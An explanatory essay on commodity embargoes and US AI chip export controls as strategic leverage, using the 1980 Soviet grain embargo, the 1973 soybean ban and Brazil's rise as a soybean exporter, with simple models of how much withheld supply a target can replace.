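# Commodity Embargoes and AI Chip Export Controls as Strategic Leverage

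## What embargoes are for and what the chip controls cover

An embargo is a government's ban, full or partial, on selling a good to a particular country. Governments have put embargoes on grain, soybeans, oil, minerals and weapons, usually to weaken a rival or push it to change a policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and for some weeks in June 2026 it also barred foreigners from two American AI models. Analysts call the state that withholds the good the sender and the state that goes without it the target.

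An export control is looser than an embargo. It requires a government licence before a listed good, technology or service may go to a given buyer or country. Officials can grant every licence, which adds only paperwork to trade, or refuse every licence, which amounts to an embargo. Much of the dispute over American chip policy is about how strict licensing should be, and for which chips.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the chip controls. It covers "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licence applications. Most rules are public, but the department can also write privately to one company and "inform" it that sales to certain customers now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls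 Directive”* (2026), the department sends such letters to American chip and equipment firms fairly regularly, and a broader public restriction often follows. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory uses American technology to make it.

### Denial, leverage and disapproval

A government that withholds a good may have one of three aims, which official statements tend to conflate. Denial means withholding a good so that the target has less of it, whatever the target then decides. Leverage is the power to obtain a concession by withholding a good or offering to restore it. Signaling disapproval means showing the government's voters, its allies and the target that it objects and will accept some loss to make that clear.

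An embargo denies the target only the supply it cannot replace or draw from its own stores. Suppose a target used to buy 10 million tonnes of wheat from the sender. If it buys 6 million tonnes from other sellers, a replacement share of 60 percent, and takes 3 million from its stores, its net shortfall is 1 million tonnes, a tenth of what the sender withheld. Besides buying from other sellers, the target can substitute by growing more wheat at home or feeding its cattle something else. Some of the sender's own wheat may also reach the target through resale or smuggling, which is called leakage.

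A large net shortfall may still produce no political concession, because the target's government can ration, blame foreigners and wait. In that case denial has worked and leverage has failed. Leverage can also succeed without any shortfall, when the threat alone wins the concession and no embargo is imposed. Lists of past embargoes leave those cases out, so they probably make embargoes look less effective than they are. An embargo can also succeed as a signal while failing at both denial and leverage. The European Community declared an arms embargo on China in June 1989, after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. China could still get major weapons elsewhere, and Russia was delivering Su-27 fighters to it by 1992. Beijing has not traded political reform for the embargo's removal, but the embargo remains in force as a statement of disapproval more than thirty-five years later.

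Denial and leverage also conflict. To use an embargo as leverage, the sender has to be willing to lift it, which would end the denial. A sender that never intends to lift it has nothing to offer, and the target may as well start building its own supply at once. So an official who defends a ban both as permanent protection and as a bargaining tool weakens one of the two cases.

The chip controls began as a policy of denial, which does not require Beijing to agree to anything. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Krige and Daniels, 2023) traces American use of such policies back to the 1940s. By the 1970s, the main goal was to keep rivals at least one generation behind in militarily important technology. CoCom, the committee through which the NATO countries and later Japan coordinated their controls on the communist bloc from 1949 until 1994, had much the same aim. According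 to Krige and Daniels, the 2022 controls went further and tried to make the gap as wide as possible. They had a commercial purpose, American technological leadership, as well as a military one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for developing and deploying the most advanced AI models.

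### Hirschman and the conditions for leverage

The classic account of trade as a source of power is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert O. Hirschman. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of central and eastern Europe. Hirschman described two ways trade makes a state stronger. The first, the supply effect, comes from using imports to stockpile what the state would need in a conflict and shifting its purchases toward reliable partners. The second, the influence effect, comes from the other country's dependence. Each country would lose its gains from trade if the other stopped trading. If a small country sells half its exports to a large one, and those goods are two percent of the large one's imports, a break would hurt the small country far more, so the large country can ask it for concessions.

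Hirschman's influence effect is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped. A country that can find another buyer or seller in a month is hardly dependent, however much it trades. To measure how exposed countries were, Hirschman squared each partner's share of a country's trade, added the squares and took the square root. The result is 1 for a country with a single partner and 0.5 for a country with four equal partners. Economists still use a version without the square root, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

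In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman found that his 1945 book had missed a consequence of unequal trade. The imbalance that gives the large country its power also makes the small country pay more attention to the relationship. Because its survival is at stake, the small country will work harder to escape than the large country will to hold on. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, sees this kind of response to American controls today. Targets of the influence effect pursue supply effects of their own by stockpiling rare earths, building up chip industries and moving trade toward friendly countries. They also retaliate, which Hirschman said little about because the countries around Germany were too weak to try. China answered American tariffs and export controls with tariffs, limits on critical minerals and restrictions on investment by American companies.

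Leverage therefore has four conditions: the target depends on the good, cannot soon replace it, suffers more from the break in supply than the sender does, and believes that supply will return if it complies.

The last of these is easy to overlook, and a rough sum shows how much rides on it. Call L the target's loss for each year without the good, T the number of years it would need to replace it, and C the cost of giving the sender what it wants. Let p be the chance, as the target sees it, that supply returns if it gives way, and q the chance that supply returns anyway. Conceding pays only if

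(p − q) × L × T > C

Suppose a ban would cost the target $10 billion a year for three years, and conceding would cost it the equivalent of $12 billion. Let p be the chance that the ban is lifted if the target concedes, and q the chance that it is lifted if the target refuses. If the target puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, conceding saves it an expected $24 billion, so it should concede. If it suspects that the sender wants the ban for its own sake, and puts p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, conceding saves it an expected $9 billion, so it should refuse, even though the shortage is the same. The sender's own losses affect q, because a target that expects the sender's farmers or chipmakers to get the ban lifted has good reason to wait. Governments do not calculate like this, and pride can greatly raise the cost of conceding once the demand is public, but the calculation is a fair guide to which facts matter.

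David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have built a framework for measuring how much of this power a country holds overall, and have used it to test Hirschman's predictions. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. But a country with middling influence over trade in general can still control a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few firms or states that others cannot quickly go around it. The American case for chip controls rests on such a position.

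### AI chips, compute and model weights

AI chips are processors built for the calculations of AI models. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the Californian company Nvidia developed for computer games. Drawing a game scene requires similar simple calculations for millions of points on a screen, so a GPU has thousands of simple cores working in parallel. AI models need the same arrangement because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph, and Nvidia then moved its investment toward AI (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

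Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, which contain billions of transistors and depend on a special high-bandwidth memory that is itself scarce. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make the most advanced ones. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that across every generation from the mid-2000s through 2025, speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations on 16-bit numbers, the shorter format that much AI work uses, and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. For 16-bit calculations, a new chip is therefore about four times as fast as one three years older. Prices doubled only about every five years. They also found that AMD and Intel, Nvidia's American rivals, were closing some of the gap, though not enough to change the market much.

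Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Developers can also use chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. This is called remote access, and much AI work everywhere is done this way. American regulators score a chip by its "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of calculations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold for needing a licence to sell to China has been 4,800 since late 2023. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the limit, scores about 2,400. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best controlled chips were 23.6 times as fast as the best uncontrolled ones before the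 recent loosening, which cuts the ratio to 3.54.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a file of numbers that often runs to hundreds of billions of them. The numbers start out roughly random, and training adjusts them using vast amounts of text and other data until the model's output is good. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can then run the model. Most leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers can use the model without getting the file. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for download and cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

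### The American measures since 2022

These are the main steps so far:

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** It redrew the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had modified to fit the 2022 limits.
- **January 2025:** In its last days it issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers for chips, with new controls on some model weights.
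- **April 2025:** The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 and, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes, let them resume about three months later.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allies.
- **December 2025:** President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.
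- **January 2026:** A new rule opened licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- **June 2026:** A directive barred foreign nationals from two models of the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the department was lifting it by 1 July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.
- **November 2026:** A rule on remote access, meant in the words of BIS (2026) to cover "data centers in third countries", took effect on 19 November and formally scrapped most of the diffusion rule, including its category for model weights.

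### Five goods compared

AI chips and model weights differ from traditionally embargoed goods, and from each other, in ways that affect every part of an embargo.

| | Grain | Oil | Rare earths | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used up or durable** | Used up | Used up | Used up in making magnets and other parts | Durable for several years | Durable; use does not wear them |
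| **Fungible** (one seller's unit serves as well as another's) | Yes, within a type and grade | Mostly; refineries suit certain grades | Yes, for a given element and purity | Partly; software ties users to one maker | Partly; models differ in ability |
| **Number of suppliers** | Several large exporting countries | Many exporting countries | China refines most of the world's supply | One dominant designer, very few advanced factories | A handful at the frontier, more with open weights |
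| **Ease of storage** | Easy for a year or more in dry silos | Possible in tanks and caverns, at a cost | Easy; volumes are small | Easy, but stored chips fall behind | Trivial; a few disks |
| **Speed of improvement** | Very slow | None to speak of | Very slow | Speed doubles in about a year and a half | Stronger models every few months |
| **Cost of copying** | Full cost of growing another tonne | Full cost of pumping another barrel | Full cost of mining and refining more | Very high; a copied design still needs an advanced factory | Close to zero |

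Some of these entries are rough. Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals, and a magnet containing them may last for decades, but magnet makers need fresh metal for each new one because little is recycled. Chips count as only partly fungible mainly because developers have built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for nearly twenty years, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a good deal of code. For weights, the near-zero figure is the cost of copying a file that someone already has. Stealing a first copy from a developer's servers is harder, and training an equivalent model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

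## The 1980 grain embargo: counting what a target loses

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of American wheat and corn to the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981. While it was in force, American agencies tracked Soviet grain imports, animal feed and meat. Their records make it possible to trace the shortfall from the ports to the farms and estimate how much of the loss remained at the end.

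The embargo was partial. A 1975 agreement required the Soviet Union to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American wheat and corn a year and let it buy another 2 million without asking. For the year to September 1980, American officials had agreed to sell it 25 million tonnes. Carter allowed the 8 million covered by the agreement and cancelled the other 17 million. He also stopped about 1.2 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal, which farmers feed to animals.

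The United States meant the embargo to reduce Soviet meat production. The Soviet Union bought little foreign grain until the early 1970s, when its leaders, who had promised people more meat, began importing feed for larger herds. According to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain Sales Suspension* (1981), Soviet grain imports averaged 14.5 million tonnes a year from 1971–72 to 1978–79, and 62 percent came from the United States. The CIA's *USSR* (1980), a forecast from the embargo's second month, estimated that about half the grain the country used went to livestock. Meat was already scarce because the state held its price low while incomes rose. Carter told Congress to expect a sharp drop in feed, the slaughter of animals that farmers could not feed, and eventually much less meat.

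President Carter imposed the embargo when conditions strongly favored it. The 1979 Soviet harvest came to 179 million tonnes, 48 million below plan. The United States had just brought in a very large crop, while other exporters were short of grain or of the means to ship it. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg made this point in the *New York Times* in September 1980, in an article kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *USSR* file on the embargo. He wrote that if the Soviet Union was ever going to be vulnerable to American "food power", this seemed the time, but he thought the embargo had failed anyway.

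### Imports: what Moscow expected and what it got

The CIA's *USSR* (1981), a secret assessment from that February, compares the grain that reached the Soviet Union with what analysts had expected before the embargo. The figures cover October 1979 to September 1980 and are in millions of tonnes.

| Supplier | Expected | Received | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | −17.5 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
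| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | +1.9 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| Others, and diverted American grain | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| **Total** | **36.0** | **27.6** | **−8.4** |

The figure in the American row falls by slightly more than 17 million tonnes because the forecast counted some barley as well as wheat and corn. The Soviet Union replaced about 8.6 million of the 17 million tonnes that Carter cancelled, a replacement share of one half, and went without 8.4 million. Argentina, which refused to cooperate with Washington, sold twice as much as expected. Canada, Australia and the European Community had promised not to make up for the missing American grain, but all three sold more than the analysts expected. Argentina, Canada and Australia supplied about three-quarters of the replacement grain.

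Very little American grain reached the Soviet Union through other countries. The CIA found no evidence of large diversions but, working from incomplete information, allowed that 500,000 tonnes might have passed through Romania and northern European ports, about 3 percent of the cancelled sales. It considered Western European reports of large shipments through Eastern Europe exaggerated.

Other counts from the time give different totals, partly because they use different years. Grain traders count from July to June, which includes the summer of 1979, before the embargo, when American ships were carrying a great deal of grain to Soviet ports. On that calendar, GAO reports, the US Department of Agriculture put the cancelled grain at 12 million tonnes and the replacement at 5.7 million. Imports came to 31 million tonnes instead of the 37 million it expected without the embargo. The shortfall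 is smaller on this count, but the Soviet Union again replaced about half of the cancelled grain. In GAO's *Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981), the Department of Agriculture calls the effect on the Soviet Union minimal in the July–June year, while the State Department, measuring from October to September, calls the effect on imports significant.

The least certain number in these estimates is how much grain the Soviet Union would have bought without the embargo, because nobody could observe it. The CIA had good grounds for its estimate of 36 million tonnes, since Soviet buyers had signalled almost at once that they would take all the grain Washington offered in October 1979. But some officials told GAO that ports and railways could not handle more than 32 to 36 million tonnes a year. If the true limit was 34 million, the embargo reduced Soviet imports by about 6 million tonnes, not 8.4 million.

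### Stocks, feed and meat

Without any stocks, the Soviet Union would have had about 8 percent less grain to feed its animals after losing 8.4 million tonnes of imports. The CIA calculated that this much grain could have produced 650,000 tonnes of pork, equal to 4 percent of Soviet meat output in 1979. But it estimated that the grain fed to animals fell by only about 2 percent, because Moscow drew heavily on its stocks. After replacement imports and stocks, the net shortfall was therefore roughly 2 million tonnes, about an eighth of what Carter had cancelled.

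It is uncertain how much of the lost grain the Soviet Union replaced from its stocks. The Soviet government never published figures on its grain reserves, so American analysts inferred them from harvests, imports and estimates of use. The Department of Agriculture agreed that feed use fell about 2 percent, but thought the embargo had made Moscow draw only 1 million tonnes more from its stocks than the 16 million it would have drawn anyway. These two changes explain a little over half of the 6-million-tonne shortfall the department estimated. Substitute feeds may account for some of the rest. *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, a newspaper report from May 1981, mentions purchases of flour and tapioca.

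Whatever the exact size of its grain stocks, the Soviet Union drew them down and so postponed part of its loss to a year with a second bad harvest, when it was more exposed. By early 1981 the CIA judged that working reserves, excluding a wartime reserve of unknown size, were dangerously low by Soviet standards. It calculated that the country would have to import more than 40 million tonnes of grain in the year to September 1981 to hold livestock production steady, but that its ports could handle about 34 million. AI chips are durable, so a target's existing chips keep working after a ban, and the shortfall affects expansion and the newest work.

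Soviet farms produced 15.1 million tonnes of meat in 1980, 3 percent less than in 1979 and 4 percent below the plan. Herds were about as large at the end of the year as at the start, but the animals were lighter. Planners gave poultry priority for good feed because birds turn it into food efficiently, and egg production rose. Milk production fell by 2 or 3 percent. Moscow also imported at least 700,000 tonnes of meat, a record. *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in April 1981, reported that meat imports had more than tripled. If so, they rose by more than 450,000 tonnes, about as much as home production fell. That fits the Department of Agriculture's finding, reported by GAO, that Soviet meat consumption per person in 1979–80 was about the same as the year before.

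Weather caused much of the loss in domestic meat production. The 1979 drought ruined pasture and fodder crops as well as grain, which made up only about a third of what Soviet animals ate. In March 1980, the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would produce 15.2 million tonnes of meat that year, compared with about 16.5 million if the 1979 harvest had been ordinary and there had been no embargo. It attributed about 70 percent of the gap to the harvest and 30 percent to the embargo.

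Soviet farm managers coped better than the same forecast implied. The analysts had assumed a normal 1980 harvest of 220 million tonnes, and warned that a crop of 200 million would cut meat output to about 14.7 million. The harvest was only 189 million, but meat output was still 15.1 million. The forecasters had relied on how Moscow behaved after earlier crop failures, when it slaughtered animals early, but this time it kept the herds and ran down its grain stocks.

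### The ports

The embargo also slowed Soviet ports, a loss that Washington had not planned and that would not show up in a count of the tonnes of grain available. The CIA estimated port capacity from the number of berths and how much they could unload. Eighteen ports had 73 grain berths, which together could unload about 150,000 tonnes a day, or 36 million tonnes over a year of 240 working days. Minor ports and rail could bring in another 2 to 4 million tonnes a year.

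American grain came in large ships from deep harbours. Argentine ports are shallow, so moving the same quantity takes about twice as many ships. The average load fell from 32,000 tonnes in 1975, an earlier peak year, to about 18,000 in 1980. The average turnaround time rose from under 20 days to 21. Some of the grain went first to Antwerp, Hamburg or Rotterdam, where workers moved it to small coastal vessels that crowded the Baltic ports. The CIA thought these changes reduced the capacity of Soviet ports by several million tonnes. It doubted that the Soviet Union could have landed much more than the 30 million tonnes it did, including soybeans, even if other countries had offered more grain.

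The finding that Moscow replaced half of the grain partly reflects the limits of Soviet ports. Argentina and Canada might have sold more if those ports could have unloaded it. For the following winter, Moscow chartered ice-strengthened grain ships for the first time, hiring six to keep cargoes moving into the Baltic.

### A formula for the replacement share

A simple, purely illustrative model helps explain why the figure is half rather than a tenth or nine-tenths. Suppose that without the ban a target would have imported a quantity Q, with a share q coming from other sellers and the rest from the sender. (Here q is a share, not the probability in the earlier sum on concessions.) The sender withholds a quantity W, and the shortage raises the price the target pays by a fraction p. The higher price has two effects.

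Other sellers send the target more as the price rises. The elasticity of supply, e, is the percentage by which their sales to the target rise for each 1 percent rise in the price, so their extra sales come to q × Q × e × p.

The target also buys less. The elasticity of demand, n, is the percentage by which it cuts its purchases for each 1 percent rise in the price, so the cut is Q × n × p. In the model, n covers everything the target does to import less, including using its stocks and feeding its animals less.

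The extra sales and the reduced purchases must between them fill the gap that W leaves:

W = Q × p × (qe + n)

Dividing the other sellers' extra sales by W gives the replacement share:

replacement share = qe / (qe + n)

In the Soviet case q was about 10/36, or 0.28, because the CIA expected 10 of the 36 million tonnes to come from other countries. Half of the grain is replaceable only when qe equals n, so e was about 3.6 times n. Other sellers responded to the higher price much more strongly than the Soviet Union did.

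Separate estimates by economists provide a check on this. *Supplier Substitutability by Importers* (Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson, 1988) uses a Soviet import elasticity of about 0.5 for wheat and 1.4 for coarse grains such as corn and barley. With those values, the formula puts e between about 1.8 and 5. Yet the paper's supply elasticities for rival exporters are mostly well under 1: 0.12 for wheat and 0.68 for coarse grains in Argentina, and 0.14 and 0.26 in Australia. Only Canada's coarse grains, at 2.64, fall within the range. Most of these figures are lower because they measure how much more a country exports in total, whereas e measures how much more it sells to one customer. Argentina could hardly grow more corn by April, but it could send Moscow corn that South American buyers would otherwise have had. Most of the replacement was of this kind, so a sender should expect a high e when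 rival sellers have many other customers, even if those sellers have no spare grain.

With n at 1, the model implies that the cancelled sales would have raised the price the Soviet Union paid for foreign grain by about 24 percent. Abbott and colleagues report that Argentine and American corn cost roughly the same in December 1979, and that Argentine corn rose to 25 percent above American after the embargo. The match is partly luck, since the implied rise is 47 percent with n at 0.5 and 17 percent with n at 1.4, but the order of magnitude is right. The premium on Argentine corn faded over 1980, as we would expect if other sellers needed a few months to redirect their ships.

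The formula is most useful for seeing what happens when q, other sellers' share of the target's imports, is small. If e stays at 3.6 times n, the replacement share falls to about 26 percent when q is 0.10, 15 percent when q is 0.05 and under 4 percent when q is 0.01. Replacement nears zero as q does, because even a large percentage increase in a tiny quantity adds little. An American embargo on a good that only the United States sold would therefore be a different instrument from the embargo of 1980. This is why chokepoints matter, and defenders of the chip controls are in effect claiming that q is low.

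There are two cautions about reading the formula that way. First, e is unlikely to stay constant. A seller with a tiny share of a market can multiply its sales more easily than one that already has a third of it, so replacement should fall more slowly than these figures suggest. Second, when q is exactly zero the model gives no replacement ever, because it leaves out new sellers. For a good that takes an advanced factory to make, that is nearly true within a single season, but over five or ten years a determined target can pay for the factory.

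### Rerouted or reduced

USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) was harsher on the embargo than any of the counts above. It concluded that the embargo had barely changed the level of American or world grain trade but had changed the routes. The Soviet Union bought elsewhere what it could no longer buy from the United States, and other customers turned to American grain.

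This is hard to reconcile with a Soviet import loss of 8.4 million tonnes, and the work of Abbott and colleagues helps explain why. They simulated the embargo in two models of world trade that used the same basic data. In the first, wheat from different countries is interchangeable, and each buyer takes whatever is cheapest after freight. If one route closes, ships take the next cheapest. In that model the embargo cut Soviet imports of wheat and coarse grains by less than 0.15 million tonnes in 1980. The second model treats grain from different countries as imperfect substitutes, so buyers are slow to leave their usual suppliers. In that model the loss was 0.8 million tonnes. Observed trade lay between the two. Moscow made a few very large switches, as in the first model, but every rival wheat exporter sold it more, as in the second.

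Even the larger loss is only about a tenth of the CIA's figure, because the two sides worked out what Moscow would have bought in different ways. The economists started from actual Soviet imports in 1980 and asked how much more Moscow would have bought at slightly lower prices, which could only be a little more. The CIA started from what Soviet buyers had said they would take. The buyers' stated plans, with an allowance for the ports, seem the better guide to one year of the embargo, because a planned economy short of feed does not buy grain on price alone. The economists' approach is sound for studying world trade, the subject of the 1986 study, where a few million tonnes are a small part of the total.

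Some people at the time thought even the count in tonnes understated the harm. The Christian Science Monitor piece published days after Reagan lifted the embargo conceded that Moscow had made up about 15 of the 17 million tonnes, partly by exporting less to its allies in Eastern Europe, but argued that the replacement was the wrong grain. Most of the cancelled grain was corn, 13 million tonnes according to the Department of Agriculture figures in The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981). Most of the replacement was wheat, an expensive feed for fattening cattle. Between 1978 and 1980, average slaughter weight fell by 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for pigs.

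This is a fair point. The State Department similarly told GAO that the Soviet Union was paying more for its grain, unloading it less efficiently and feeding its animals a worse mixture. The article's second argument is much weaker. It held that after such a bad harvest Moscow would have bought another 15 to 20 million tonnes, about half of it American, so the embargo had deprived the country of far more than 17 million tonnes. Soviet ports could not have handled the extra grain, because the 36 million tonnes of imports the CIA had originally expected would already have brought them close to their limit.

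### How long the embargo seems likely to last

The duration of the Soviet grain embargo mattered as much as the amount of grain withheld. Lundborg (1987), in *The Economics of Export Embargoes*, modelled the embargo and found that expectations about how long an embargo will last are important both to its success and to its effect on the sender's own producers. A government that expects a ban to end within a year will use up its grain stocks and keep its breeding animals, since a slaughtered herd takes years to rebuild. One that expects a permanent ban will cut herds to fit the feed it can count on, sign long contracts with other sellers and invest in its own farms.

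Moscow seems to have bet in 1980 that the embargo would be short, and it had reason to. By July the Republican platform demanded an immediate end to the embargo, and in September the Senate voted to block money for enforcing it, though the House was unlikely to agree. Moscow could have read the same press reports that are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's file.

A sender has less leverage if the target expects the ban to be short, as in the earlier calculation of concessions. But if the sender keeps the ban in place, that expectation can make the shortage worse, because the target has drawn down its stocks and put off finding other supplies. In principle the Soviet Union was in this position by the winter of 1980–81, with low reserves and a second bad harvest.

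But by then the other sellers had adjusted. With the embargo still in place, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to import about 34 million tonnes in the year to September 1981, as much as its ports could handle. Only 8 million of that would be American. The CIA forecast 10 million from Argentina, compared with the 3 million it had expected before the embargo. It estimated that ending the embargo would add perhaps 100,000 tonnes to Soviet meat production in 1981, less than 1 percent. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted tighter controls, had warned in January 1981 that the United States could probably use grain as a weapon only once, because the Soviet Union would spread its purchases among more suppliers within two or three years.

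In 1980 the Soviet Union signed an agreement to buy 22.5 million tonnes of Argentine corn, sorghum and soybeans between 1981 and 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*. The contract committed both countries for five years, whatever Washington did next. *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, a Department of Agriculture study (Zeimetz 1987), found that the embargo had little short-term effect on Soviet feed and livestock. It also found that, in the longer run, Soviet leaders reconsidered their growing dependence on imported grain. The embargo was one cause, alongside poor harvests, a shortage of hard currency and the falling value of Soviet energy exports relative to the food they paid for.

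## How buyers replace an unreliable supplier: soybeans and rare earths

Soviet buyers got through 1980 mostly on existing grain that other customers would otherwise have bought. This kind of replacement takes weeks or months. A slower kind begins when a buyer decides that a seller is unreliable and pays for something new, such as a mine, cleared farmland, a factory, or a product that needs less of the withheld good. The new capacity usually arrives too late to relieve the shortage that prompted it, but it can keep producing for decades, competing with the country whose ban helped create it.

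People who warn that embargoes drive buyers to other suppliers usually cite the American soybean ban of 1973 and China's restriction of rare earths in 2010, but both cases are less clear-cut than the warnings suggest.

### The soybean ban of 1973

Farmers want soybeans mainly as feed for chickens, pigs and cattle, which eat the protein-rich meal left after crushing removes the oil. In the early 1970s they also fed their animals a great deal of meal made from Peruvian anchovies. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, ruined the anchovy catch in the winter of 1972–73, and feed makers rushed to buy soybeans instead.

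*A Brief Review of the Consequential Seventies* (Coppess, 2019) describes how the Soviet Union, with the help of American credit, bought about 726 million bushels of American wheat, feed grains and soybeans in the summer of 1972. The purchases practically emptied American grain stores, leaving little grain or feed to meet later demand. By June 1973 American farmers were getting $10 a bushel for soybeans, roughly three times the price a year before.

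In June 1973, while Congress was investigating Watergate, President Richard Nixon banned exports of soybeans and cottonseed to hold down inflation. He wanted cheaper feed at home and had no quarrel with the buyers. The ban covered every customer, so it was not strictly an embargo. Once it became clear that the new crop would be larger than expected, the administration ended the ban and reinstated the contracts by 1 October, about three months after the ban began.

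Japan was the largest customer for American farm products. It imported 97 percent of its soybeans, and American farmers supplied 90 percent of what it used. They also grew about 70 percent of the world's crop, so Japan had few other sellers to turn to. By the replacement formula for the 1980 embargo, Japan could have replaced no more than about a quarter of the withheld soybeans, because so few of its imports came from other sellers. The administration also cancelled contracts that Japanese firms had already signed, without first consulting the Japanese government.

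The Heritage Foundation's *Food Exports and the U.S.-Japan Trade Deficit* calls the result of the soybean ban Japan's worst food crisis since the Second World War. That is a strong claim for a three-month interruption, but Japanese people eat soybeans directly, as tofu, miso and soy sauce, so the ban alarmed shoppers as well as farmers. The paper's more useful point is that the ban gave Japanese farm lobbies a good argument against relying on imported food at all.

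### Japan and the Cerrado

The Japanese government made "food security" a policy aim and looked for another supplier. It settled on Brazil, particularly the Cerrado, a savannah covering about a quarter of the country. The region's soils are acidic and poor, and most people thought it unfit for large-scale farming. According to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025), Japan set up its aid agency, JICA, in 1974. JICA then joined the Brazilian government in PRODECER, a jointly funded programme that ran for about twenty years. Japan financed new farms and some of the research on soybean varieties and pests, while Brazil was responsible for roads and other infrastructure.

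Brazilian farmers increased their soybean planting from 19 million acres in 1977 to 117 million in the 2024 season, while American farmers increased theirs from 58 million to 86 million. More than 60 percent of Brazil's crop now comes from the Cerrado. Brazil overtook the United States in soybean exports in 2013, and by 2024 it was exporting 3.8 billion bushels a year, compared with 1.8 billion from the United States.

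The dates do not support a simple story in which Nixon's embargo held down feed prices but lost the United States the world soybean market. Brazil already had its 19 million acres in 1977, and JICA's *Background of the Cerrados Agricultural Development* dates the start of the Japanese programme to 1979. Colussi and colleagues accept that the programme had little effect on production in the 1970s, and they note that correlation may not be causation. Much of the early growth came in the temperate south of Brazil, where soybeans replaced other crops.

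Brazil had also begun developing the Cerrado before Japanese money arrived. JICA's account describes a settlement scheme in Minas Gerais in 1973 and a much larger federal programme, POLOCENTRO, from 1975 to 1982. The state gave farmers in the region cheap loans. From 1978 it also charged them city prices for diesel, although the nearest refinery was on average 1,500 kilometres away. Farmers' children who already knew how to run large machines moved north from the crowded south.

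The science behind Brazil's soybean industry began before the embargo, and some of it was American. *The Brazilian Green Revolution* (Nehring 2022) traces it to joint US-Brazilian commissions in the late 1940s and early 1950s, one of which picked soybeans as a crop worth research. American aid agencies spent more than $8 million between 1951 and 1966 on remaking Brazilian agricultural colleges along the lines of American state universities. An American soil scientist shared the 2006 World Food Prize with two Brazilians for working out how to farm the Cerrado's acid soils. The United States therefore helped create its competitor, but decades of technical aid probably contributed more than the three-month embargo.

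Scholars disagree about how much Brazil's rise owes to its land. Daryll Ray, in *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map*, stresses that the Cerrado offered more than 400 million acres for new crops while American cropland was roughly fixed. Hopewell (2016), in *The accidental agro-power*, denies that natural endowment explains Brazil's rise and argues that people had to construct its comparative advantage. Hopewell's account is more convincing, at least for the Cerrado, because nobody could grow soybeans there profitably until researchers had treated the soil and bred plants suited to the tropics.

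Chinese demand also contributed to Brazil's expansion, and nobody could have predicted it in 1973. According to the agricultural economics magazine Choices, China's soybean imports grew by more than 11 percent a year from 2000, and its share of world soybean trade rose from 25 percent to 65 percent by 2016–17. Most of Brazil's added soybean acreage feeds Chinese pigs and chickens. Japan still buys most of its soybeans from the United States.

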